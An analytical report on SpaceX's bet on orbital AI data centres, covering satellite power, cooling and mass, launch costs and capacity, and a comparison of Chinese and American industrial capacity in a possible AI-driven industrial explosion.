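SpaceX told investors that the main limits on AI's growth are the physical tasks of making chips, building data centres and generating power, and concluded that "control of the physical stack" will determine AI's future. Such control has not yet put SpaceX ahead in AI models. Its Grok models trail those of Anthropic and Google, even though SpaceX owns what it believes are the largest AI training centres in the world and prices its computing well enough that both companies rent it.

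Google owns large data centres and is among the leaders in AI, which fits SpaceX's argument. Anthropic is a counterexample, because it competes with Google for first place while renting much of its computing, some of it from Google. A leading model needs hardware, but a company can rent it, and once the company has enough, research skill and data seem to matter at least as much. SpaceX's own behaviour also suggests this. If Grok needed only more chips to take the lead, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep Colossus for itself. Instead, it rented the chips to a competitor and bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools.

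The argument is stronger as a claim about money. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, up from 48% in the previous quarter. The owners of scarce hardware were collecting a growing share of what the best models earned. This trend could reverse as new data centres open. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted by EconoTimes, argues that SpaceX's expansion needs customers outside the technology sector.

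SpaceX depends on other companies for its AI chips. Nvidia supplies the chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic. SpaceX plans to make chips with Tesla and Intel in a venture called Terafab, but in June 2026 the venture had only a general framework, with no agreed timetable or budget for specific projects. Nvidia can sell its next chips to SpaceX's competitors, and it has invested about $800 million in Reflection, which rents computing capacity from SpaceX.

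Rockets have played no part in these deals so far. Anthropic rents from SpaceX because SpaceX had many chips running in Tennessee, and a company with no launch business could have offered the same deal. SpaceX expects its rockets to matter if AI computing moves into orbit, because they would let it switch on new chips there before "competitors without such access".

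## Data centres in orbit and the demand for launch

AI has given the launch industry little work so far. Orbital data centres could change that, because a single large one would weigh more than everything the world sent to orbit in 2025. SpaceX has the most ambitious plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, cleared it to deploy up to a million computing satellites under the name Starmind (Riley 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). The resulting demand for launches depends on how heavy these satellites are and whether they can compete with data centres on the ground.

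### Power, cooling and repair in orbit

An orbital data centre gets its electricity from solar panels. Designers usually choose a dawn–dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which follows the line between day and night, so the satellite is in sunlight almost all the time, though it still needs batteries for occasional eclipses. *When to compute in space* (2025) describes such a design in low Earth orbit, where launch is cheaper and signals reach the ground quickly. SpaceX expects a panel in space to produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same area on the ground, because it avoids the losses caused by night, clouds and the atmosphere.

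Cooling is harder. A data centre on the ground gives its heat to air or water, but a satellite has neither around it. Pumps have to carry the heat from the chips to a radiator, a panel that gives it off as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here ε is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1), σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, A is the area of all the radiating faces and T is their temperature in kelvin. Because of the fourth power, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. With an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of surface radiates about 410 watts at 27°C and about 700 watts at 69°C. But the radiator has to stay cooler than the chips, which limits how hot it can run. The radiator also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth.

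The FCC's notice of SpaceX's application describes a system that relies mainly on laser links between satellites, including the existing Starlinks, which can pass data on to the ground. This design suits answering users' questions, known as inference, better than training large models. Inference takes a lot of computing but sends only a little text back and forth, and one satellite may be able to do it alone. SpaceX mentions it as a suitable job for its satellites. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the satellites would have to fly close together with very fast links.

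Fast particles from the Sun and deep space can corrupt a chip's data or slowly damage the chip itself. Google tested its AI chips in a proton beam for *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), the study behind its Suncatcher project. The memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose Google expected over five years in a shielded satellite. Radiation therefore looks like a manageable problem for Google's chips, at least in low orbits.

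Technicians can't go to a satellite to replace a broken part, so SpaceX plans to test its hardware thoroughly before launch and move work to other satellites when something fails. Chips also become outdated, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes that operators replace the computing hardware every four years, within a range of three to five. The building, cooling system and grid connection of a data centre on the ground can serve several generations of chips, but an operator in orbit has to launch new panels and radiators with each generation unless it finds a way to replace the chips alone.

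### SpaceX's AI1 satellite

SpaceX presented a draft design for AI1, the first Starmind satellite, in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), the satellite would supply its chips with 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, roughly what one rack of recent AI chips uses on the ground. It would measure 70 metres from tip to tip, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747-8, and fly at about 600 km.

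AI1's 110-square-metre radiator would stay edge-on to the Sun and shed about 1,400 watts per square metre from its two faces combined. The total, 154 kW, is just above the satellite's peak power. To shed that much with an emissivity of 0.9, the radiator would have to run at about 69°C. At 27°C it would shed only about 90 kW, less than the chips need even on average. The design is consistent with the physics, but it leaves little spare cooling at full power.

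Nvidia unveiled the computer for these satellites, Kyber Galaxy, on 1 December 2026. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes it as a modified version of a standard Nvidia rack, at a third of the size and weight. Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (2026) reports that it has 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculations, and should launch in 2027.

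Weight matters most for launch. Tech Times reports about 70 kW per tonne for AI1, or 14 kg per kW. If that figure refers to peak power, the satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory adds up the mass of the panels, batteries, radiators and other parts and gets a much higher figure of 34–59 kg for each kW that reaches the chips. At that ratio, a satellite with AI1's average power would weigh 4–7 tonnes.

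The two designs have solar panels of similar size. SpaceX's figure of 250 watts per square metre implies about 600 square metres for AI1, and Turyshev's model gives about 680 for the same average power. The radiators differ far more in size. Turyshev's model needs about 300 square metres, nearly three times what SpaceX plans, although part of the gap may come from counting one face instead of two.

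AI1's 14 kg per kW seems ambitious but not absurd when compared with Starlink V3, which has already flown. SpaceX says up to 60 V3 satellites fit on a Starship that can lift 100 tonnes, so each should weigh at most about 1.7 tonnes. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a V3's panels produce about 100 kW, assuming 400 watts per square metre, which works out to 17 kg per kW. At AI1's more cautious 250 watts per square metre, it would be 27 kg per kW. The comparison is loose because a V3 carries large antennas where AI1 would carry chips and a radiator.

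A different layout might save more mass. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels, which would also serve as the radiator. Each panel of one to four square metres would power its own chips and shed their heat, which would reduce wiring. This should suit inference better than training, because the chips would be far apart.

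### What other companies have planned and flown

The AI computers in orbit so far are far smaller than AI1. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite of about 60 kg in November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100, a chip that uses less than 1 kW. The company trained a very small language model on the chip, which showed that ordinary data-centre chips can work in orbit. But cooling one chip is much easier than cooling 72 newer ones packed closely together. Investors put $250 million into Starcloud in August 2026, at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to Riley.

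Google took a more gradual approach with its Suncatcher project. Its study describes a group of 81 satellites within a circle two kilometres across, close enough for very fast laser links. In 2025 Google announced plans to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. Google is one of the few AI leaders with its own chips, but it has no rocket, so it depends on others to launch Suncatcher.

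Blue Origin, which has its own rocket, applied to the FCC in March 2026 to launch up to 51,600 computing satellites under the name Project Sunrise. But the rocket, New Glenn, was grounded for much of the year, and Amazon has already booked many of its future flights. Cowboy Space, which wants to launch 20,000 orbital data centres, has not yet flown its rocket. The FCC is still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centres, according to *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026).

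China was early to launch a group of satellites of this kind. In May 2025 it launched the first 12 of about 2,800 satellites planned for the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a project of the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space. The satellites have laser links and run an AI model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. They mainly analyse data collected in space, so that the operator can send down results instead of huge numbers of raw images. They don't compete with data centres on the ground, and even a small network of them can be useful.

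### How many launches a gigawatt needs

SpaceX's long-term goal is a satellite that provides more than 100 kW per tonne, or less than 10 kg per kW. At 10 kg per kW, a gigawatt of computing weighs

1,000,000 kW × 10 kg/kW = 10,000,000 kg = 10,000 tonnes

which is 100 Starship flights with 100 tonnes each. It is also nearly four times the 2,712 tonnes that the whole world launched in 2025, by BryceTech's count. The table repeats the calculation with heavier satellites.

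| Mass per kW | Basis | Tonnes per gigawatt | Starship flights | Multiple of the world's 2025 upmass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | SpaceX's long-term goal | 10,000 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 14 kg | Draft AI1 design | 14,300 | 143 | 5.3 |
| 34 kg | Turyshev, low end | 34,000 | 340 | 12.5 |
| 59 kg | Turyshev, high end | 59,000 | 590 | 22 |

These numbers are based on every Starship carrying a full 100 tonnes, which none has done yet. Folded solar panels are bulky, so AI1 satellites might fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit.

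Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites, according to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026). If every launch carried AI1 satellites, SpaceX could add about 1 GW of orbital computing a year. It expects to add ten times as much on the ground in 2027 alone, according to *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026), which covers the company's October call with investors. Regulators could approve more launches, and SpaceX told investors in August that it hoped to launch Starship at least once a day in about a year, according to *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026). Daily flights with full loads would carry about 2.6 GW of AI1 satellites a year.

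SpaceX's stated goal of adding 100 GW a year requires launching about a million tonnes a year, or 10,000 flights of today's Starship, which is 27 a day. Musk said in August that he expected SpaceX to exceed a million tonnes a year and that it might eventually reach ten million.

According to Riley, SpaceX will lose its FCC licence unless it has one satellite operating by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. The last step would mean adding 250,000 satellites a year for two years. At 2.1 tonnes each, launching them would take more than 5,000 Starship flights a year, not counting replacements. Because the first deadline is so late, the licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build the system soon.

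If orbital data centres work, they will need launches for as long as they operate. An operator whose satellites last four years has to replace a quarter of its fleet every year. At 10 kg per kW, keeping 1 GW in orbit would take 2,500 tonnes of replacement satellites a year, nearly as much as the world launched in 2025. For a launch company, this could be a steadier source of captive demand than Starlink, which can serve its customers with a far lighter fleet.

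### At what launch price does orbit pay?

An orbital data centre saves its owner the cost of ground power and buildings, but adds the cost of a satellite and a launch. Turyshev compares them with a formula that, without its terms for communication and operation, is

(L + B) × m ≤ C

Here L is the launch cost per kilogram, B is the cost per kilogram of building the satellite, m is the satellite's mass per kW, and C is the cost per kW of the equivalent infrastructure on the ground. Turyshev puts C between $10,000 and $40,000. At 40 kg per kW, that leaves $250–1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount.

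*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives a much more optimistic estimate. Using SpaceX's figure of 10 kg per kW and a projected Starship price of $200 per kilogram, it puts the cost of launching 1 GW at $2 billion, which it describes as modest compared with the cost of building a data centre on the ground. At Turyshev's 40 kg per kW, the same launch price gives $8 billion. The papers also count different costs, since the $2 billion covers the launch but not the satellites.

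Google's Suncatcher study instead compares the cost of launch with the cost of electricity. It estimates that launch prices could fall to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and that launching a satellite would then cost roughly as much per kW per year as a ground data centre spends on energy. This is a harder test for orbital data centres than Turyshev's, because a ground data centre's electricity bill is small compared with the cost of building it.

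The owner's savings on the ground therefore matter as much as the satellite's weight. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 1 kW of chips for four years costs about $1,750. The table uses Turyshev's formula to show how much a company could spend per kilogram on building and launching a satellite if it saved only the cost of that electricity, or if it saved the infrastructure costs he assumes.

| Saving on the ground per kW | At 10 kg per kW | At 14 kg per kW | At 40 kg per kW |
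|---|---|---|---|
| $1,750 (four years of electricity) | $175 | $120 | $44 |
| $10,000 (Turyshev's low figure) | $1,000 | $700 | $250 |
| $40,000 (Turyshev's high figure) | $4,000 | $2,800 | $1,000 |

SpaceX's long-term cost goal for Starship is at most $185 per kilogram. If putting a data centre in orbit saved only the cost of electricity, launch at that price would be too expensive even for the lightest satellite, before counting the cost of the satellite itself. If it saved $40,000 of infrastructure, today's Falcon 9 might almost be cheap enough for a satellite weighing 10 kg per kW.

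The cost of building the satellites could decide whether orbital data centres can compete with those on the ground, and SpaceX has not published it for AI1. At a build cost of $1,000 per kilogram, a satellite of 40 kg per kW would cost $40,000 per kW, more than even the most expensive ground infrastructure in the table, before paying for launch. A satellite of 10 kg per kW would cost $10,000 per kW, which leaves plenty for launch if ground infrastructure is expensive but nothing if it is cheap. SpaceX's experience of mass-producing Starlink satellites may therefore matter as much here as its rockets.

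Turyshev's figures also favour orbit by leaving out differences in lifetime. If a building and its grid connection serve three generations of chips while each satellite serves one, only a third of the ground infrastructure cost should be compared with the cost of each satellite. The low figure of $10,000 per kW then becomes $3,300, or about $5,000 with electricity. That allows $500 per kilogram for a satellite weighing 10 kg per kW, and about $125 at 40 kg per kW.

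The best argument for putting data centres in orbit is that they could get power sooner than on the ground. Turyshev cites projections that American data centres will need 17–46 GW more power on average in 2028 than in 2023, and points out that grid connections and equipment may take longer to arrive than the chips. A chip with a useful life of four years loses a quarter of that life if it waits a year for electricity, so an AI company might pay more for orbit than the power itself is worth. But this works only if launches are available sooner than grid connections, and Falcon 9 is booked years ahead. Orbit also has less to offer in countries where a new data centre can get power quickly.

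Most independent estimates still find that computing is cheaper on the ground. Canales reviewed four cost models, which estimate that computing in orbit costs from about one and a half to more than three times as much. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application, but Turyshev's separate analysis reaches a similar conclusion. To compete on cost, orbital data centres would probably need a fully reusable Starship, satellites close to SpaceX's target weight and very cheap mass production, all at once. All three are physically possible, and SpaceX is better placed than anyone to achieve them, but the first two are unproven and the third depends on a factory that SpaceX hasn't finished.

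### Musk's forecasts and SpaceX's warnings

Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. But SpaceX warned in the filing for its share sale that the plan involved unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

The law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that SpaceX privately expects to fail. Musk's forecast also came while the company was preparing to raise money. More usefully, the prospectus says that computing satellites at scale need full reuse of Starship, which SpaceX has yet to achieve, to be "economically compelling". The company could launch the first ones without it.

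The planned dates have moved both earlier and later. In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX expected to begin deployment "as early as 2028", but that same month it announced that it would launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027. In September its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, again gave 2027 for the first satellites, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). The latest target, reported after Musk spoke to investors on 7 November, is the third quarter of 2027, with "massive scale" by 2029 (Liang, 2026, *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers*).

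These dates can all be consistent if SpaceX launches prototypes in 2027 and begins regular deployment in 2028. The prototypes seem to have slipped by about six months since June, a modest delay for a new spacecraft. SpaceX aims to have its new satellite factory in Bastrop, Texas, producing AI satellites and solar cells by the end of 2027, so large numbers before 2028 look unlikely. A successful AI1 flight would show that the cooling and the chips work at this size, but showing that the satellites are cheap enough would take at least a few hundred of them and a record of how long they last.

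SpaceX also needs further permission, because the FCC accepted its plan for avoiding space debris only for satellites below 600 km, and four of the six altitude bands in the licence are higher. The FCC did not carry out an environmental review. Amazon told the FCC in March that the project was "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan", and Altman has questioned whether it could provide a meaningful amount of computing. Both compete with SpaceX, but the launch figures support their doubts for at least the next few years.

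### Who gains if computing moves to orbit, and who gains if it doesn't

If orbit became the cheapest place to run AI, the launch leader would control something that every AI leader needed. SpaceX would probably rent out computing in orbit, as it now does on the ground, instead of selling launches to AI companies. AI1's design lets customers choose chips from different makers, so Google might fly its own processors on SpaceX's satellites. Musk told investors in August that SpaceX launches competitors' satellites at the same price it charges everyone else, but equal pricing is little help to a customer who can't get a booking.

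Even then, competition from data centres on the ground would limit what SpaceX could charge. Suppose a kW of computing cost $20,000 on the ground and $15,000 in orbit. SpaceX could keep at most the $5,000 difference before its customers went back to ordinary data centres. At 10 kg per kW, a full Starship carries 10,000 kW, so SpaceX could make up to $50 million per flight. That would be a very good profit on a launch, but it would not give SpaceX control over the AI industry. SpaceX would have much more power if AI companies could not get more electricity on the ground at any reasonable price.

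Nvidia's position would also limit SpaceX's advantage. The August report on the SpaceX earnings call describes SpaceX's partnership with Nvidia as exclusive, but *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new platform could also go into other companies' spacecraft. Blue Origin or Starcloud could then buy the same computer, and SpaceX's advantage would be limited to its rockets and satellite factory.

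Cheap orbital computing would turn a country's lead in launch into a lead in AI, whereas an AI company might hope for the reverse. If most new computing went into orbit, American AI companies could expand much faster than Chinese ones, provided SpaceX served them. Chinese developers would have to wait for China's reusable rockets or keep building on the ground.

If data centres on the ground stay cheaper than those in orbit, AI will add little to the demand for launch. The likely customers would need computing in space anyway, for example to analyse satellite images before sending them down. Turyshev considers this a credible early use, along with computing built into communications satellites. Ten megawatts of such computing would take more than 80 AI1 satellites, but these would fit on two full Starship flights. SpaceX would still have Starlink and its data centres on the ground, and it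 has discussed using a simplified version of the Starmind computer there too. The AI leaders would not need rockets, and most would have no reason to buy them.

An AI lead does not produce launch capacity, so a leading AI company would still need someone to build and launch its satellites. But the lead might help it make good use of orbit. A company with a better model earns more from each kW, so it can outbid others for space on a rocket. AI might also help engineers design lighter satellites, and halving the mass per kW adds as much data centre capacity in orbit as doubling the number of flights.

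AI revenue could pay for rockets more directly. SpaceX planned $35–40 billion of capital spending for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 金融界, more than twice what it had spent on Starship by the middle of the year. Most of its recent capital spending has gone into data centres on the ground. Putting a tenth of that quarter's budget into launch pads and Starship factories would roughly match the Space segment's capital spending for all of 2025. SpaceX can move money this way because it owns both the AI and the launch businesses. Anthropic's payments help to fund this spending, but SpaceX will own any rockets built with the money.

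## Energy, factories and machines that build machines

An orbital data centre needs solar cells, AI chips and a rocket, all made in factories that run on electricity. A country with far more electricity and factories than its rivals might therefore overtake them in space, even if it started behind in both AI and launch. China is the obvious candidate because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and produces more of most materials and machines that a space industry uses.

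### China and the United States compared

The figures in the table are rounded and are for 2024 unless otherwise noted. They come from national statistics and from industry bodies such as the World Steel Association and the International Federation of Robotics. Most of the gaps are so wide that another year or two of data would hardly change the comparison.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
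| Electricity generated | About 10,000 TWh | About 4,400 TWh |
| Generating capacity added in the year | About 430 GW | About 50 GW |
| Share of world manufacturing, by value added | About 28% | About 17% |
| Crude steel | About 1,000 million tonnes | About 80 million tonnes |
| New (not recycled) aluminium | About 43 million tonnes | About 0.7 million tonnes |
| Solar cells | More than 80% of world output | A few per cent at most |
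| Battery cells | At least 75% of world output | Less than 10% |
| Industrial robots installed | About 295,000 | About 34,000 |
| Humanoid robots shipped, 2025 | More than 80% of roughly 13,000 worldwide | A few hundred |
| Advanced AI chips | Makes its own, but fewer and less efficient ones | Designs most of the best, which Taiwan mostly makes |

The size of China's manufacturing lead over the United States depends heavily on how output is measured. By value, Chinese factories produce about 1.6 times as much as American ones. By weight, China makes more than 12 times as much steel and about 60 times as much aluminium. American factories earn more per tonne because they make many expensive goods, such as aircraft and medical equipment. For a country trying to build many power stations and factories quickly, the weight of output probably matters more than its value.

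China is also adding electricity faster. American generation grew by 0.1% a year between 2008 and 2023, and then by a little less than 3% a year until 2025, according to SpaceX. Chinese generation grew about twice as fast in those last two years, from a base more than twice as large, so China added between four and five times as much electricity each year. Its lead in new capacity is even larger, but most of that capacity is solar and wind, which produce full power only part of the time.

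Chinese factories installed almost nine times as many industrial robots as American ones, or about five times as many per dollar of manufacturing output. Humanoid robots are still too few to matter to either economy.

Chips are the main exception to China's lead. The most advanced ones require machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and Chinese chipmakers have had to manage without them.

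### What limits rocket and satellite production

None of the bulk goods in the table limits launch today. The upper stage of a Falcon 9 weighs about 4 tonnes empty, so the 165 upper stages that SpaceX used up in 2025 contained at most 660 tonnes of metal, about a thousandth of even America's small aluminium output. China threw away more metal, because almost all its rockets were single-use. If they averaged 50 tonnes empty, its 93 launches that year used up about 4,700 tonnes. Chinese smelters produce that much aluminium in roughly an hour.

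Suppose instead that the world launched a hundred times the 2025 upmass, or about 270,000 tonnes a year. That would take 2,700 full Starship flights. A Starship holds around 5,000 tonnes of propellant, about four fifths of it liquid oxygen, and making a tonne of liquid oxygen takes very roughly 600 kilowatt-hours. Making all the oxygen would take about 6.5 TWh a year, less than 0.2% of American electricity. An empty Starship contains about 400 tonnes of metal, mostly steel. Even if SpaceX scrapped every vehicle after one flight, it would need just over 1% of the steel made in the United States, though about half of the stainless steel.

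The satellites would be a bigger problem than the rockets. If they were all like SpaceX's draft AI1 satellite, at about 2.1 tonnes each, factories would have to build about 130,000 a year, or 350 a day. That is far beyond any satellite factory today, but ordinary output for a car plant. Each year's satellites would carry roughly 20 GW of solar panels. American factories made fewer solar cells than that in 2024, while China installed about 280 GW of panels domestically. The satellites would also need nearly 20 GW of AI chips, about twice what SpaceX expects to add on the ground in 2027.

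At a hundred times today's scale, solar cells, chips and automated assembly would become serious limits, while steel and electricity for launch still would not. China is strong in two of those three. At today's scale, the main limit on launch is a shortage of tested reusable rockets and of pads to fly them from.

### The industrial explosion in three stages

The size of a country's industry today would matter less if factories could multiply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to pass through three stages, starting after AI can do most mental work.

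In the first stage, AI directs human workers. The estimated tenfold gain in physical output needs no new kind of machine, so this stage could begin early. But the gain happens only once. When every worker and company is about as productive as possible, output can keep growing quickly only if something adds to the workforce.

Robots do that in the second stage. Factories would make parts for one another's machines, and together they could reproduce the whole network, so no single robot would have to build a copy of itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because existing tools and workplaces suit human bodies. Growth would start slowly because building millions of robots would take years, whereas a company can run millions of copies of an AI model soon after training it.

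The third stage is atomic-scale manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products almost atom by atom. Small organisms can reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria populations double within hours and fruit fly populations within days, while rat populations take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar infer that very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks. This is the most speculative part of their argument, because nobody knows how to build a machine that can both copy itself as a fruit fly does and make other products, such as turbines. This stage is little help in judging which country is better placed now.

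### How long would a robot doubling take?

The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took about six years to double. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's machines and plenty of AI to run them, the robots and factories could double in about one year.

One way starts from existing factories. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of value. If they had made only new buildings and equipment, they would have replaced everything they had in about two years:

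5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If each new machine started work as soon as it was finished, growth would compound and the doubling would take closer to a year and a half. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for what this calculation leaves out. It is too optimistic because large factories often take more than a year to build and people currently do about half the work by cost. But automated factories can run all night, and better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Overall, they estimate a doubling time of a year or slightly less.

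The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the robot's maker already has a factory. Rapid growth in the number of robots would require new factories, which would have to recover their costs in one or two years instead of the usual ten. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it again to about one. Davidson and Hadshar reasonably put less weight on this method because it depends on the price of a robot that does not yet exist.

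Later doublings could be faster, because manufacturers learn as they build. If the cost of making a robot halves, the number of robots can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after one to five doublings. With a middle value of three and an initial doubling time of one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three eighteen months and the three after that nine months, so the robot population grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years. If this pattern continued forever, there would be infinitely many robots after six years, so some physical limit has to break it.

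### A second estimate, from what industries buy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's mental work at a competitive cost. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed tables of this kind in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could rearm.

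In a simplified form, the calculation looks for the highest growth rate g that satisfies

x = Ax + dKx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the materials and services each industry uses up per unit of output, K gives the machines and buildings it needs, and d is the rate at which these wear out. Everything the economy makes goes into running it, repairing it or enlarging it. Robots and chips replace workers, so the economy can manufacture its own labour.

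Binder finds that such an economy could double its output roughly every year with the production methods of 2017. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take about 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly partly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce.

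These rates describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double when starting from today's economy. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. For the first doubling, the United States would have to add an average of 1,100 TWh a year, around nine times its recent pace. China would need only four or five times its recent pace, which gives it an advantage in the early years of the build-out.

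The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both assume AI that can run machines as well as people can, and Binder himself considers current systems far from AGI. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objected that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show that the growth is compatible with what machines can already produce but don't show that companies and governments would organise an economy this way.

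### Where the growth could break down

Binder argues that mineral shortages would not stop an industrial explosion, because mining is only about 1% of output. If mining became ten times as expensive, it would still make up less than a tenth of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar add that people have repeatedly predicted that shortages would end economic growth, but substitutes, better mining and more efficient use have so far prevented that.

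But a cheap input can still be essential. The equation above assumes that every industry grows at the same rate, so an industry that cannot keep up holds back all the others until engineers find a substitute. A new mine often takes ten years or more from discovery to production. In ten years, an economy that doubled annually would grow about a thousandfold. AI could find ore faster and robots could dig at night, but somebody still has to drill, build roads and get permits. The economy might then grow in jumps, slowing each time it ran short of something.

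Energy is a slower and more predictable limit. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. A switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time towards two years. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so it would have less to build before switching.

The supply of magnets could also favour China. Many robot motors use strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply of these metals. The United States could open its own refineries, but for the first few million robots it would probably have to buy from China or use weaker motors.

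Chips are the hardest part to multiply. A robot that sees and plans needs a lot of computing, on board or in a data centre. If each robot needed about 1 kW of AI chips, ten million would need 10 GW. Tasks that machines cannot do limit growth less than they seem to. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This does not work for a chipmaking machine that only one company can build, because spare workers could not learn what its engineers know within a year or two.

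### Terafab

SpaceX and Tesla are trying to get around the chip shortage by making their own chips. Their joint venture, Terafab, aims eventually to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year. Run continuously, one year's output would use about 8,800 TWh of electricity a year, twice what the United States generates and nearly as much as China does. That demand helps explain Elon Musk's interest in putting computing in orbit. But at 10 kg per kW, a terawatt of satellites would weigh 10 million tonnes and take 100,000 full Starship launches.

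The first phase is far smaller. SpaceX and Tesla have committed $16.8 billion to a site about 70 miles from Houston, Texas, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). They plan 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, with chipmaking, packaging and testing in one place. The total cost could reach $119 billion, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*. SpaceX can afford the first phase, which costs less than half of what it planned to spend on capital projects in the last quarter of 2026.

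Time and knowledge are scarcer. Musk told investors in October that Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it. The companies announced the venture in March 2026, so even on this schedule they would reach large-scale production about two and a half years after the announcement. A one-year doubling time leaves no room for delays like that unless builders start each factory long before anyone needs it.

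Terafab also relies on existing chipmakers. Intel joined in April 2026, and Musk has confirmed talks with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips (DCD, *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*). He also expects ASML and other toolmakers to deliver their machines sooner than usual (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). If these suppliers cannot increase output, faster deliveries to Terafab will delay deliveries to another chipmaker, with no net gain worldwide.

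The plant is expected to employ only 3,000 people, or one for every $5.6 million of initial investment, so cheap robot labour would save little inside it. Robots could help more with construction and with making the tools, but the slowest step may be learning to produce working chips reliably, which takes many trial runs.

### Could a country lose the AI race and win the industrial one?

If factories can build more factories, a country that already has many might be able to dominate industry without reaching AGI first. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states could do this, and why such states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. The idea applies mainly to China. Russia is also authoritarian, but its industry is far too small.

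Existing factories are the best reason to take the idea seriously. Robots need motors, batteries, metal parts and people who know how to mass-produce them. China has all of these, often within a few hours' drive of one another. If robot-makers in China start with several times as much usable equipment as those in America, the American robot-makers will have to double theirs at least one extra time to catch up.

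Fast permits could add to this advantage. A government that faces few lawsuits or local votes can approve a power line or a mine quickly. American local governments can refuse projects. DCD reported that in September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, a major data-centre hub, voted to pause new data-centre applications. But rules vary widely within the United States. Texas welcomed Terafab, and xAI opened its first data centre in Memphis within months. Binder expects a state that bans robots to lose investment to a neighbour that allows them.

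The argument also assumes that an authoritarian government can direct more money into growth. A government that does not need to win elections can hold down consumption for longer. China invests around 40% of its national income, and the United States a little over 20%. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests everything doubles in about 12 months, while one that reinvests half takes 20.

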